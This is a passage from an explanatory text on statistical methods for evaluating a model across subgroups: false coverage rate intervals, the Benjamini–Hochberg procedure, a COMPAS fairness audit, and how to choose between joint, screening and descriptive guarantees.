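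Frostig and Benjamini (2025), in *Improving the false coverage rate adjusted confidence intervals*, shorten the adjusted interval for selection by a threshold in one direction, such as reporting only languages that score below 0.75. This selection tends to pick scores that are too low by chance, so the main risk is an upper limit that is too low. Their interval extends about as far above the score as the adjusted one and about as far below it as the unadjusted one. If five of 20 languages fell below the threshold, the interval for a language with 40 items would run from roughly 12.4 points below its score to 15.8 points above it, about 11% shorter than the adjusted interval. The midpoint moves towards the other languages' scores, so this method also shrinks the estimate.

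An analysis can select different subgroups on each run, and often does when each run splits the data at random. *The stable false discovery rate* (2026) extends the false coverage rate to a report that pools several such runs. For each subgroup in the pooled report, the evaluator can use the smallest interval that contains all the intervals from the runs that selected it. The pooled report then keeps its overall guarantee, but its intervals get wider when the runs produce different results.

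### Flagging subgroups

Sometimes an evaluator only needs a list of subgroups to investigate. The corresponding guarantee limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged subgroups that the evaluator should not have flagged. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

1. For each subgroup, compute a p-value for the hypothesis that its score is acceptable.
2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
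3. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m.
4. Flag the k subgroups with the smallest p-values.

With 20 languages and α = 0.10, the thresholds are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and so on. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.019, and the rest are above 0.10. The procedure flags all four languages, while Bonferroni's correction at the same 10% level uses 0.005 for every language and flags two. The difference is often smaller. In a trial of support for premature babies at eight sites, Gelman and colleagues found significant effects at seven sites without adjustment, six with Benjamini–Hochberg and five with Bonferroni, all at the 5% level.

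Cherian and Candès use this procedure to flag subgroups but require joint validity for the certificates described earlier. They reason that falsely flagging a subgroup does less damage than falsely certifying that a model treats it fairly. They also expect most subgroups to be acceptable, so they measure false flags as a share of all flags rather than of all subgroups tested.

Cherian and Candès applied the procedure to COMPAS, the risk tool for criminal defendants, with data on 6,781 people. A false positive here is someone whom COMPAS labels high-risk but who does not reoffend within two years. They looked at combinations of race, sex and age for groups whose false positive rate was more than five points above the average, and set the false discovery rate at 10%. (The paper gives the number of groups as 58 in one place and 48 in another.) The procedure flagged nearly every group of defendants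 under 25. Among Black defendants, it found the disparity mainly in the younger ones, a pattern that an audit by race alone would have missed.

A second search looked for groups with a positive predictive value at least five points below average, meaning that a high-risk label was less often right for them. It flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25. These groups are nested, so the three flags are much weaker evidence than three separate findings. If the data overstate the problem among young white women, all three flags could be wrong. A false discovery rate of 10% is an average over many possible audits, so more than 10% of the flags in any particular audit can be wrong.

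The proof covers large samples in which no group is vanishingly rare and the target is known beforehand. It also requires that the groups be disjoint or the scores be 0 or 1. The COMPAS search falls outside these conditions because its target, the average false positive rate, came from the same data. Cherian and Candès still expect the method to work, and they tested it on income predictions for Californians, with 1,000 trials at each sample size from 100 to 3,200. The measured false discovery rate stayed well below 10% throughout, including in two tasks that did not meet the conditions. This was partly because few groups had true disparities exactly at the tolerance, where false flags are most likely.

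As with the false coverage rate, adding subgroups can weaken the protection for the others. Suppose the smallest p-value among 20 languages is 0.03 and the rest are above 0.10. The procedure flags nothing, because 0.03 exceeds the threshold of 0.10/20, or 0.005. If the evaluator adds ten subgroups that obviously fail, the language with 0.03 ranks eleventh out of 30. Its threshold rises to 11 × 0.10/30, or 0.037, so the procedure now flags it, even though the evidence about that language is as weak as before. This could not happen with Bonferroni's correction.

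### Choosing a guarantee for the decision

These are the margins for a 40-item language at an accuracy of 0.80, in a family of 20. The two shrinkage rows use the spread of true means from the Swahili example:

| Method | What it promises | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, Bonferroni | All 20 intervals contain their means with probability 95% | ±19.1 points |
| False coverage rate, five of 20 reported | On average, at most 5% of the reported intervals miss | ±15.8 points |
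| Unadjusted | 95% for any language chosen before seeing the scores | ±12.4 points |
| Robust empirical Bayes | 95% on average over the 20 languages | ±10.2 points |
| Ordinary empirical Bayes | 95% on average, if the true means are normally distributed | ±7.2 points |

Someone certifying that a model harms no group needs a guarantee that covers every group, because one false certificate can leave a harmed group without help. Shrinkage is the worst choice here. Suppose the company passes a language when its interval lies entirely above 0.65. Swahili's true accuracy is 0.60, but its ordinary empirical Bayes interval would pass it in about two runs out of three. With valid joint intervals, the chance of wrongly passing even one language is at most 5%.

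The weaker guarantees make more sense for screening. A false flag leads to some extra testing, and the evaluator can correct it by collecting new items for the flagged languages. If screening flags five languages out of 20, joint intervals of ±5 points for those five require about 2,100 new items, compared with 11,700 for all 20. Rothman's argument about following leads is strongest when someone will check each lead. But a language without a flag may still have a problem that the test had too few items to detect, so a screening report should give the number of items in every subgroup.

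An evaluator who only wants to describe a model's profile can reasonably publish unadjusted intervals. Savitz and Olshan (1998) defend this practice in epidemiology in *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons*. They and their critic Thompson agree that researchers should seldom use hypothesis tests, but Thompson holds that any reported p-values need adjusting. The two sides disagree less than the title suggests, because a description makes no claim about which result stands out.

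But readers will look for the lowest score anyway. As an informal remedy for tables of tests, Gelman and colleagues suggest telling readers how many significant results to expect by chance. The equivalent for a table of 20 pointwise 95% intervals is a note that about one will probably miss its true mean. Shrunk estimates can also help with a profile, for example when a company divides a translation budget among languages and cares about its total error. The raw scores and item counts should appear next to the shrunk estimates, because a reader who sees only Swahili's shrunk score of 0.73 cannot recover the observed 0.60.
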